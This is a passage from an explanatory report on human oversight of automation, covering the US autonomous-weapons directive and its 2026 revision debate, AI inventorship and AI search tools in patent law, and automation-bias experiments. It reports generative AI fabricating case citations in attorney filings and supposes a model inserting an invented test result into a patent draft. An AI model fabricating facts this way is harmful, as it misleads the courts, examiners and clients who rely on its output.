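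A commander who launches an autonomous weapon is more like a flow manager than a controller, because the commander and the flow manager both set the conditions in advance and leave the individual encounters to somebody or something else. But if the flow manager's plan is bad, a controller downstream can deal with it, and nobody has that role when an autonomous weapon operates without supervision.

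### Senior review and its exemptions

The directive's main safeguard is that senior officials must review and approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before the military puts it into service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

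Four kinds of weapon skip this review and go through the department's ordinary approval processes:

1. semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
2. operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number;
3. operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed craft on deployment;
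4. autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to equipment.

The defensive exemptions apply only to weapons that target equipment rather than people. They allow for the fact that a crew facing a dozen incoming missiles cannot deliberate over each one. Bainbridge made a similar allowance for the fastest industrial failures. The exemptions also rely on supervision in the conditions where it is hardest, and Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

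In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. A waiver removes the need for the senior approvals, but the separate testing requirements and the law of war still apply. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* sets out notification requirements for these waivers, for inclusion in the part of federal law that governs the armed forces.

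Outsiders otherwise have little to go on. DefenseScoop describes the department as largely unforthcoming about how it has applied the directive.

### A hypothetical drone under review

Suppose the Army wants a small attack drone. A soldier launches it towards an area of ten square kilometres, where it searches for up to half an hour. Its software compares the camera image with pictures of enemy armoured vehicles, and the drone dives on the first match. The enemy jams radio signals, so the drone must be able to find and attack a target without contact with the soldier.

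The drone is autonomous because the soldier has chosen a class of vehicle and not a particular one. None of the exemptions applies, because the drone searches for targets instead of defending anything, and it uses lethal force.

At the development stage, the three officials ask whether the design leaves room for appropriate human judgment. The Army might answer that the company commander exercises it by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, after checking for civilians nearby. The officials must also verify that the drone will stay within its limits and that a realistic test plan exists. They must verify, too, that its targeting logic accounts for the risk to anything that is not a target, such as a tractor that looks like an armoured vehicle from above. Government lawyers complete a preliminary review.

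Several years later, officials must approve the drone again before it enters service, this time based on results instead of plans. The Army must have demonstrated that the controls, training and tactics allow soldiers to exercise appropriate judgment. Tests must have shown how the drone performs in realistic conditions and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended. Somebody must also be monitoring for changes in its surroundings or data that could make it fail.

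Suppose the officials approve the drone and a commander launches it. Twenty minutes later, it finds an armoured vehicle and destroys it without anyone having seen the target first. The strike complies with the directive if the commander used the drone as approved and took appropriate care under the law of war.

If the Army later wants the same drone to attack supply trucks in a city, both the targets and the environment have changed. Such a substantial difference puts the drone outside its original approval, so it has to go through both stages again.

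### The decision-support gap

If the engineers remove the drone's autonomous mode, it sends back video, draws a box around each vehicle it recognises and waits for the soldier to tap one. The recognition software makes the same mistakes as before, but the drone is now semi-autonomous and no longer needs the senior review. The review would still apply if the engineers had kept the autonomous mode as a backup against jamming.

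The exemption makes sense if the soldier examines the picture and rejects the tractor. But if the soldier taps whatever the software highlights, the two drones will destroy much the same things. The directive still requires testing, training and legal review for the drone that needs a tap, and officials must document why it is exempt. However, three senior officials do not have to be satisfied that human judgment works in practice.

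Software that nominates targets for other weapons can fall entirely outside the directive, which does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems." For example, a program might study satellite images and rank buildings for attack, but not fire anything itself. An officer approves a building from the list, and an aircraft drops a guided bomb on it. The bomb is semi-autonomous at most, because a person selected its target. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly enough to include related equipment, so a lawyer could argue that the program is part of one. Even then, the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons would exclude it from the senior review.

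This gap matters because militaries already use such software on a large scale, including in the 2026 US campaign against Iran. Time is the obvious difficulty. An officer who has to approve 300 nominations in a twelve-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each, even without breaks. That might be enough time to identify a tank in an open field, but it is not enough to establish who lives in a building.

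Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that decision-support software can degrade the judgment needed to comply with the law, because people defer to the software, cannot see how it reached its answer, and substitute its statistical estimate for a legal assessment. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) places much of the risk before the final decision, in the analysis of people's daily movements and the development of targets. It also acknowledges that AI could reduce civilian harm by giving commanders a better picture of who is in the area.

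Extending the senior review to every program that informs a strike would be impractical, because it would cover weather forecasts and digital maps. A workable rule needs a threshold, and Congress considered one in 2026.

### NSPM-11 and the revised directive

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gives the secretary of war (the administration's name for the secretary of defense) 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires yearly reviews after that. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command.

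The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This describes a human on the loop better than one in it, and because the memorandum sets no deadline for corrective action, the correction might come after the strike. The memorandum neither repeats nor repeals the requirement for appropriate human judgment, but emphasises accountability instead. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) also presents accountability as one of the memorandum's main aims. Accountability determines who answers for a bad strike, but it does not give that person the means to prevent one. A commander without those means is in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

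Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later. Gallego (2026) was concerned about any revision that would speed up fielding, compress testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. His office published several of his six questions. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, what would protect civilians in countries that host US forces, and whether the department had briefed allies on the weapons it was deploying. He also asked whether the department had considered that an adversary might cause an incident with an autonomous weapon to turn a host country against US bases. Gallego wanted answers by 26 June.

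The 90 days ended on 3 September, which matches the early-September deadline reported in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The update was still pending when Tan wrote in late July, and no revised directive appears to have become public by early December. The memorandum did not require Hegseth to publish one, and it separately ordered a classified annex. The 2023 text therefore remains the best public guide to the rules.

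The department is already expanding its use of autonomy. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that two months later officials were working to near-term deadlines for the command.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The memorandum also addressed whether a supplier can impose its own limits. Anthropic, whose AI model Claude the military was using, wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human oversight, and that surveillance on that scale threatened civil liberties. The restriction on weapons would have excluded systems that Directive 3000.09 permits after review. The Pentagon maintained that it must be free to use the technology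 for any lawful purpose, and that the government, not a private company, should decide how the military operates. In February 2026, according to Just Security, the department rejected the safeguards, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and turned to its competitor OpenAI. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, puts the lost contract at $200 million and notes that legal battles followed. NSPM-11 largely adopts the Pentagon's position. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

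### The defence bill

Congress could make human judgment a legal duty, which the department could not revise by itself. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added more detailed requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and to intervene or terminate its use of force. The system would need fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and it would have to give its controllers adequate monitoring data.

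Under the draft, commanders and operators would exercise "ultimate human responsibility," which, according to Just Security, includes understanding the context in which they use the weapon. The draft also required training in how to question and override an AI system's output. These provisions applied to AI used in targeting as well as to autonomous weapons, so they would have covered some of the decision support that the directive leaves out.

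Two other duties would have made it easier to check whether oversight works. Systems would have to record the data and logic they used to select targets, and the department would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. An investigator could use the records to see what an operator knew before approving a strike. But records of the system's reasoning do not show how long the operator spent reviewing it or how often operators refused to approve a strike, and Just Security found that few of the Senate proposals specifically require reports on overreliance or civilian harm.

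The draft prohibited using AI and autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also have prohibited AI in choosing nuclear targets, but the draft did not, so a person could decide to launch using a target list produced by software.

Another prohibition barred autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment. Senator Elissa Slotkin's original version had allowed the defense secretary to waive this in extraordinary circumstances, if the weapon's error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators. The committee removed the waiver, which made the prohibition stricter but also eliminated one of the few measurable standards in the debate.

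The committee was willing to see autonomous weapons in service, and its draft urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft also relied on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check the systems, while the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The House took a different approach to decision support. Its section 1524 would have required the department to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about force. A workable rule needs this kind of threshold to separate a ranked list of buildings, which recommends a strike, from a weather forecast, which only informs one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Clark, a Hudson Institute analyst, as saying that strike-planning tools like those used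 in Iran would now need "some kind of governance."

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, combining its own June draft with the bill that the House passed in July. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) includes autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and standards for autonomous defences against small drones. Its testing provisions cover the operational testing office's deputy directors and the availability of that office's annual reports. The negotiators could keep, combine or drop the June provisions on human judgment, nuclear launch and decision support, so those drafts are not a reliable guide to the final wording. The bill does not become law until both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

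### British, NATO and UN wording

Britain's wording is similarly flexible. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement." That involvement may be live supervision or limits that people set before the weapon is used. A British commander could probably use the hypothetical attack drone too, if the ministry judged that limits on its area, time and targets were enough for the context.

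The principles NATO adopted in 2021 call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. They also require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles apply to military AI in general, so they cover target-nomination software as well as weapons. But they are broad commitments, with no approval procedure like the American senior review.

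Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for years under a treaty on conventional weapons. In 2019, their expert group agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. A draft the group was negotiating in 2025 used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control," which combines the two main terms in the debate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has gone further and called for a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control or oversight.

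None of these formulas specifies how much human involvement is required. The American directive is the most developed in one respect, because it names the officials who must decide whether the involvement is sufficient and lists what they must verify.

### "Meaningful" control or "appropriate" judgment

Many campaigners and some governments prefer "meaningful human control," a term that the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. They object that "appropriate" sets no minimum. The department that wants the weapon also decides how much judgment is appropriate, and could conclude that very little is enough.

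They also argue that the law of war requires decisions about particular circumstances. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. The road may have been empty when the hypothetical drone was launched at ten. By twenty past, a bus full of families could have stopped beside the armoured vehicle, and the commander's careful decision would no longer have fitted the circumstances. A person watching the video could have called off the attack.

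Defenders of "appropriate" judgment reply that last-moment human control is not always an advantage. A ship's crew may have no time to approve each shot against incoming missiles. A drone that depends on a radio link becomes useless if the enemy jams the link. A guided weapon may also hit its target more accurately than a person could, and a tired operator with a blurred picture and three seconds to act might not notice a civilian bus. On this view, careful testing and a well-chosen search area can protect civilians better than a person with an abort button.

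The disagreement is over how long a decision made before launch stays valid. The commander's information will probably still be accurate when a weapon strikes after searching an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes, but it will not be if the weapon has spent hours over a town. A rule could therefore set tighter limits on area, duration and type of target where civilians are likely to be present. The directive requires a weapon to stay within the limits its commander intends, but does not restrict how wide those limits may be.

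"Meaningful" is no more precise. The Senate bills, like the civilian policies Green reviewed, do not fully define it. Its advocates do at least ask for a person who understands the situation and can still change the outcome, which an observer could look for.

When software helps select targets, requiring human "judgment" can demand more than requiring human "control". An officer who approves targets from a software-generated list has complete control, since no bomb falls without approval. Whether the officer exercises any judgment depends on what the list shows, how much time there is to check it and whether anyone expects a refusal.

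## Human inventors and human examiners in patent law

Mistakes in patent law develop more slowly than those in air traffic control or war, and they are easier to undo. If the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) wrongly grants a patent, a competitor can ask the office to reconsider or a court to cancel it. Until somebody pays for that challenge, other companies may buy licences they do not need or stay out of a market. But nobody has to spot the error within a minute, so if human review fails here too, the speed of events cannot be the reason.

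Patent law has two requirements for human involvement that people often confuse. The inventor, meaning whoever had the idea, must be human, and a human examiner decides whether the idea deserves a patent. Only the second is oversight in the sense of a person checking something before it takes effect. An office could keep either requirement without the other, by letting software grant patents to human inventors or by having human examiners grant patents on machines' inventions.

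US courts have held that the wording of the Patent Act requires inventors to be human. For examiners, the Act requires the director of the patent office to have each application examined, but it does not specify how much of the work a person must do.

### Thaler's machine inventor

US law bases inventorship on conception, the forming of the invention in a person's mind. Courts require "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention," a definition repeated in the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025). The inventor must have a specific solution, developed enough that a person with ordinary skill in the field could make it work without extensive research. A general goal or research plan is not enough. An engineer who builds a prototype from another person's finished design is therefore not an inventor, even if building it was difficult.

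In July 2019 Stephen Thaler, an AI developer, filed two US patent applications, one for a drinks container with a fractal surface and one for a flashing light designed to catch attention. He named his system DABUS as the only inventor of both and maintained that he had contributed nothing to their conception. Because the law requires a sworn statement from the inventor, he submitted one on DABUS's behalf, along with a document that purported to assign him DABUS's rights. The USPTO replied that the applications were incomplete without a human inventor.

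In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit rejected Thaler's appeal because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual." The Supreme Court had already held, in a case about a different law, that "individual" in a statute means a human being unless Congress indicated otherwise. The appeal judges found no such indication in the Patent Act, which refers to an inventor as "himself or herself" but never "itself" and requires inventors to swear to what they believe. Thaler argued that patents on AI-generated inventions would encourage innovation, but the judges called this speculative and said it could not override clear wording.

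The judges also did not decide whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help. Because the USPTO chose not to dispute Thaler's account of the facts, the court never examined whether DABUS had worked alone.

In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), five judges of the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that British law requires a human inventor too. Thaler had also argued that he owned the inventions because he owned the machine. The judges rejected this because an invention is not tangible property that passes automatically to the owner of whatever produced it. The British patent office had also assumed that his factual claims were true.

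Courts elsewhere disagree about how much the human has to do. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2024 that only a natural person can be an inventor and that an application must name one, as Bird & Bird's *AI Inventorship* explains. But the court accepted an application that identified Thaler as the person who "caused the artificial intelligence DABUS to generate the invention," according to MLex, a legal news service. The Artificial Inventor Project, the group behind Thaler's applications, reports that a Swiss court ruled similarly in 2025. Britain and the European Patent Office (EPO) both refused when Thaler tried naming himself, and an EPO appeal board upheld its refusal in February 2026. South Africa granted a patent naming DABUS in 2021, but its office checks only the formalities of an application, not whether the invention is new.

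In Germany, a person may therefore qualify as the inventor just by running the AI system, if the applicant discloses this. US law requires conception, and the USPTO has given two different accounts of how that requirement applies when an AI model helps develop the invention.

### From significant contribution to conception

The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) borrowed its test from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 case about people who invent things together. Under the Pannu factors, each joint inventor must:

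- contribute significantly to the conception of the invention or its reduction to practice, which means making it work;
- make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention;
- do more than explain well-known concepts or the state of the art to the real inventors.

The 2024 guidance applied these factors even to a person working alone with AI. At least one human had to contribute significantly to each claim (a numbered statement defining what the patent covers). The office accepted that an AI system "may perform acts that, if performed by a human, could constitute inventorship," but still allowed a patent if the human contribution was significant enough.

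In November 2025 a new director, John Squires, withdrew that approach. He reasoned that the Pannu factors compare people with other people, so they do not apply when a lone inventor uses an AI system, which is not a person and cannot be a joint inventor. The replacement guidance treats AI as an instrument, like laboratory equipment or a research database. AI may "provide services and generate ideas," but the human must still have conceived the invention by the ordinary standard. The Pannu factors still apply when several people work together, but only to determine which of them are inventors.

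Patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) call the change a "point of emphasis." They argue that the case law is the same, but that the new leadership wants examiners to read it more flexibly and with more sympathy for applicants. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law* (2026) describes the new test as simpler but arguably less clear when AI supplies some or all of the core idea.

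Neither version binds the courts. As of mid-November 2026, judges had not taken a position on the 2025 approach, according to 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on an alert from the US law firm Nixon Peabody.

### A chemist and her model

Suppose a chemist wants a drug that blocks an enzyme without damaging the liver. She describes this to an AI model, which proposes a molecule that nobody has made before. A laboratory synthesises it, she tests it, and it works. She applies for a patent on the molecule and names herself as the inventor.

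Under the USPTO's 2024 guidance, a chemist who used an AI system to find a drug molecule could have struggled to qualify as an inventor. Presenting a problem to the system was not enough, and neither was recognising that its answer was valuable, especially if any competent chemist would have seen the same thing. Routine testing did not count either. The guidance did allow for experiments in unpredictable fields, often including drug chemistry, where a scientist may not have the invention in mind until a test succeeds. The chemist could also have qualified by constructing her prompt to draw out a particular solution, or by altering the molecule significantly. The law firm WilmerHale (2024) noted that the USPTO published a worked example about a cancer drug alongside the guidance.

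Under the 2025 guidance, a person who asks an AI model for a molecule is its inventor only if she conceived it. Before the model answered, she had only a goal, which has never been enough. After reading the answer, she could describe every atom, and she may argue that the complete idea then formed in her mind with the help of a tool. The guidance gives her some support, because it cites old cases in which inventors used other people's ideas without those people becoming co-inventors. The obvious reply is that reading a structure is different from conceiving it, since a colleague who handed her the same molecule on paper would be the inventor.

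| What the chemist did | 2024 guidance | 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Stated the goal and ran routine tests | Probably not an inventor | Unclear, because it depends on whether she can adopt the model's idea as her own |
| Wrote a prompt designed to elicit a particular solution | Could be an inventor | Stronger case the more of the molecule she already had in mind |
| Altered the model's molecule significantly | May be an inventor | Stronger case, but she must still have conceived the whole molecule |
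| Ran an experiment whose success nobody could have predicted | Could be an inventor | Could be an inventor under the older case law |

These are interpretations, not rulings, but they show something odd about the change. Taken literally, the newer test is harder for someone working alone, because she must have conceived the whole invention, whereas the 2024 test required only a significant contribution. The newer test is easier only if the law credits her with whatever her tool produced, which the guidance never quite states.

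### Who checks the inventor's name

The chemist signs an oath or declaration that she believes she is the original inventor. The USPTO presumes this is correct, and neither version of the guidance requires applicants to declare whether they used AI. An examiner with a reasonable basis for doubt can demand more information, but the application describes a molecule and what it does, and normally contains nothing about whose idea it was. In 2024 the office expected that applicants would rarely need to submit information about inventorship.

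The USPTO can act firmly when misconduct leaves evidence. In a 2026 notice about fraud, it said it had terminated more than 3,800 applications for rule violations since the beginning of fiscal year 2025, and described a continuing effort to identify unauthorised representatives. An investigator can establish that a representative had no right to act, but it is much harder to establish what a chemist had in mind before she used an AI chatbot.

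Most inventorship disputes have to wait for a lawsuit. Inter partes review, the procedure competitors most often use to challenge a patent at the patent office, considers only earlier patents and printed publications, so it cannot address who the inventor was. In court, a company accused of infringement has a motive to raise the question and can demand notebooks, emails and AI prompts. But only a small percentage of patents reach court.

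The Federal Circuit ruled in April 2026 that a patent with the wrong inventors is invalid if the error cannot be corrected, according to WilmerHale's *Federal Circuit Patent Watch* (2026). The case did not involve AI. Fortress Iron, a fencing and railing company, had sued a competitor over a deck railing, but its patents omitted a Chinese co-inventor, as Bloomberg Law's *Inventorship Issue Dooms Railing Patents at Federal Circuit* (2026) reports. Fortress asked the court to add his name, but the statute requires notice and a hearing for everyone concerned, and nobody could find him, according to Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026).

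The ruling might matter for AI because, if a model conceived one claim of a patent, there is no missing person to add as an inventor. Nixon Peabody warns in an alert, as described by 商傳媒, that a single claim of this kind could invalidate the whole patent, including claims that people did invent. That extends the ruling well beyond its facts. US law ordinarily judges the validity of each claim separately, so a court might cancel only the claim without a human inventor. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) raises the separate problem that a project's records may show plenty of human activity without establishing who conceived anything.

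The alert advises companies to keep their prompts. An instruction to search the genetic data of particular cancer patients for genes that meet stated conditions suggests that a person directed the work. If the prompt only requested every possible treatment in a cancer database, the company would need evidence of creative selection or testing afterwards. A court could examine these records, but a company that knows this can also write its prompts with the court in mind.

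### What the human-inventor rule is worth

AI models now generate compounds, designs and code that would count as inventions if a person had thought of them. When the USPTO asked for comments in 2023, the American Intellectual Property Law Association said that people still made the core inventive decisions. An international federation of patent attorneys thought AI was becoming creative enough to make patentable contributions while the human only pointed it to a problem. The federation's view has proved more accurate, and it closely describes the chemist's situation.

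One argument for refusing patents on what AI invents by itself is that society grants these temporary monopolies as an incentive, and software needs none. The 2024 guidance warned against "locking up innovation created without human ingenuity." Without some limit, a company with enough computing power could claim large numbers of molecules that no employee had thought about.

The Artificial Inventor Project replies that the people who pay for the software and any later development do respond to incentives. Most of the cost of a new drug comes from clinical trials, not from discovering the molecule. A company that cannot get a patent may keep the discovery secret or never develop it. The project also argues that taking credit for a machine's inventive work is unfair to human inventors.

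The rule is a weak way of keeping people involved, because it reliably stops only applicants who admit that no human had the idea. According to the project, Thaler's two applications had passed a preliminary British examination for novelty and inventiveness before he told the office that a machine was the inventor. If he had named himself, probably nothing in the ordinary process would have stopped him, although lying about inventorship can be a crime in the United States.

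The requirement for a human inventor matters more for valuable patents, because competitors challenge those. A drug company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to make sure its chemists contribute something and write it down. The requirement therefore deters careless paperwork as much as it tests human ingenuity. It does nothing for safety or accuracy, because catching a model's mistakes is the examiner's job, not the inventor's.

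### AI tools in the patent office

An examiner must work out what each claim covers, search for earlier documents that disclose the same thing or make it obvious, and check that the application explains the invention well enough for others to use it. Of these tasks, AI has changed the search most. Millions of earlier patents might be relevant, and they are written in many languages with inconsistent terminology.

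Since 2022 US examiners have had Similarity Search, a tool that compares the text of an application with US and foreign patent documents and returns a ranked list. The examiner can steer it by emphasising certain passages or technical categories. Another tool compares images for design patents, which protect a product's appearance. Machine learning also helps assign applications to technical categories, which affects who examines them. In October 2025 the USPTO began a pilot in which software sends participating applicants a list of up to ten relevant documents before an examiner takes up the case, so that they can amend or abandon a weak application early.

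The EPO uses machine learning for similar jobs, including classification, search and translation.

Both offices use these tools to support decisions. The USPTO was once much warier of generative AI. Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that the USPTO's chief information officer barred examiners and other staff, in an internal memo, from using it for any purpose over concerns about security and bias.

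Before rejecting a claim, a US examiner must identify earlier documents and explain in writing how they disclose the invention or make it obvious. A junior examiner's decision also needs the signature of a more senior colleague authorized to sign it. At the EPO, a division of three examiners is formally responsible for granting or refusing a patent, though one of them normally does most of the work.

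These duties guard much better against a wrongful refusal than a wrongful grant. If the software ranks an irrelevant document first and the examiner relies on it, the applicant's attorney will object within months. If the software misses the one document that should have defeated the patent, the examiner allows the claim and nobody in the process has a reason to complain. The examiner's signature shows that a person made the decision, but not that the right document was on the list.

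Unlike controllers, examiners also get little feedback on such mistakes. A missed document may be discovered only when a competitor pays for its own search years later, and usually nobody does. An examiner could therefore come to trust a tool because they have never seen it fail, which is one way automation bias can develop.

### Twenty hours in two years

In February 2026, the average application waited 22.2 months for a first response and 27.9 months for a final outcome, according to USPTO testimony (2026). Applications spend most of that time in a queue. By the usual estimate, a US examiner has about 20 hours to read an average application, search for prior art, write the decision and deal with the applicant's replies. Examiners get more time in complex fields, and senior examiners get less because the office expects them to work faster.

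Twenty hours is far longer than the minute a controller has, or the two and a half minutes per target of an officer who approves 300 in a shift, but it is short for a search through everything ever published about a subject. An examiner who spends eight of those hours searching might read a few dozen documents properly, and a good ranking of the documents could make that time far more productive.

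A search tool's effect on examination depends on how the office uses the time saved. If a tool finds the best documents in two hours instead of eight, the examiner could spend the other six looking where the tool is weak, such as in old journals or product manuals. The office could also cut the examiner's time allowance to reduce its backlog. It has a reason to do so, since Squires told Congress that he aimed to cut the wait for a first response to 20.2 months by the end of fiscal year 2026. With a shorter allowance, the person who signs would have less chance to find anything the software had missed.

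Dutta (2026), in *OIG Reports in Brief*, covers an inspector general's report that urges the USPTO to govern its AI tools better so that it can oversee them effectively. Better governance would help, but it would not by itself show how often a search misses a decisive document, or whether examiners find that document anyway. The office could measure both by running the tools on applications whose decisive documents are known, or by using seeded errors, and it could publish the results without revealing any invention.

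### Attorneys who file what AI drafts

Attorneys increasingly use AI to draft the papers that examiners read. Under a USPTO rule, anyone who presents a paper to the office certifies that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances," they believe its factual claims have evidentiary support and its legal arguments have a proper basis. The rule mirrors the one for lawyers in federal court. It applies to every paper, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and violations can lead to sanctions or endanger the patent.

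*USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order Involving Hallucinated Cites* (Nikolaidis, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the office publicly reprimanded a California patent attorney over citations that generative AI had invented in a chart setting out how a court should interpret a patent's claims. The citations were to the record of the patent in dispute, so the attorney could have checked them by opening the file. *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI* (Kass, 2025) describes what appears to be the same episode, in which a San Francisco attorney admitted that AI had fabricated nearly all of such a chart and effectively lost his place in the case.

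Kline (2026), in *In re Mitchell*, writes that the attorney Brian Mitchell used a second AI tool to review the first one's work, but that erroneous citations still reached the court. A second model may help catch errors, but the person who files the paper has the duty to make a reasonable inquiry.

An earlier USPTO disciplinary case, *In the Matter of Anthony Matos*, arose from citations in a trademark dispute that nobody could verify, and ended in a settlement. Matos said his practice had no access to the case reporters he cited, which the trademark board did not accept as an excuse. The board did not discuss AI, but IP Ethics Law infers that he may have admitted using it, because the order required him to take AI training.

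False citations are relatively easy to catch when an opponent has every reason to look them up, but a patent application has no opposing party to check it. Suppose the chemist's attorney asks a model to draft her application, and it adds a plausible test result at a dose she never tried. The examiner has no laboratory and will usually take the result as true. The chemist is the person most likely to recognise the mistake, provided she reads the draft before she signs.

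## Experiments on people who check automated recommendations

The chemist reading her attorney's draft, the officer with 300 nominated targets and the traffic manager with a proposed schedule all have to notice when a machine is wrong. Since at least the early 1990s, psychologists have run experiments on how well people do this. The experimenters plant the errors, so they know exactly how many the participants missed, which is an advantage over records of real systems.

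### Complacency and automation bias in the laboratory

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people use a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the experimenters measured how many of these the participants noticed. Its detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing what it had missed.

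This was early evidence that automation complacency, checking a system less when it has usually been right, affects performance. The experiment compared constant with varying reliability, not good automation with bad. The effect disappeared when participants had nothing to do except monitor, and they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied. Half an hour of testing is much less demanding than a night shift, but the result suggests that people neglect an automated task mainly when manual tasks compete for their attention, as they do for a busy controller.

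Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes how eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced each event and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong, but said that the gauges and the map were always right.

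The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18. Skitka and her colleagues called these errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the automation gave no alert. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and following it was an error of commission. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six.

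The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent, so overrating it did not cause these mistakes. Their answers to a questionnaire would have seemed suitably sceptical. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

The aid was still worth having if the only goal was to reduce the total number of errors. Students who used it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it, because its correct prompts prevented more errors than its mistakes caused.

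The participants were students earning course credit, and they faced no consequences for mistakes. They could also check the aid against perfectly accurate instruments, which few real overseers can do. An officer reviewing a software-generated target list, for example, has no instrument that shows whether a building is a barracks.

### Errors that almost never happen

People are also more likely to miss things that are rare, even without automation. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this prevalence effect in 2005 by having people search artificial images of baggage for target objects. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of images containing a target fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, and that trained radiologists and security officers are also susceptible to the effect.

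Most laboratory searches are far easier than real ones in that their targets appear more often. In *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, Wolfe (2016) compares the usual experiment, where half the images contain a target, with North American breast screening, where three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer.

The effect seems to continue at even lower rates. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

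Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. One explanation is that people who repeatedly answer "nothing there" start to answer too fast. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead blame drifting attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tested 60 people on searches in which targets appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials. The cause matters because a button that lets reviewers take back their last answer would help those who clicked too quickly, but not those whose attention had drifted.

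People can also miss errors that don't look the way they expect. Wolfe describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small white nodules. The experimenters had added a picture of a gorilla to one set of scans, and 20 of the radiologists did not report it. A reviewer with a checklist of known software faults could overlook a new kind of fault in the same way.

### Why a better system can have a weaker check

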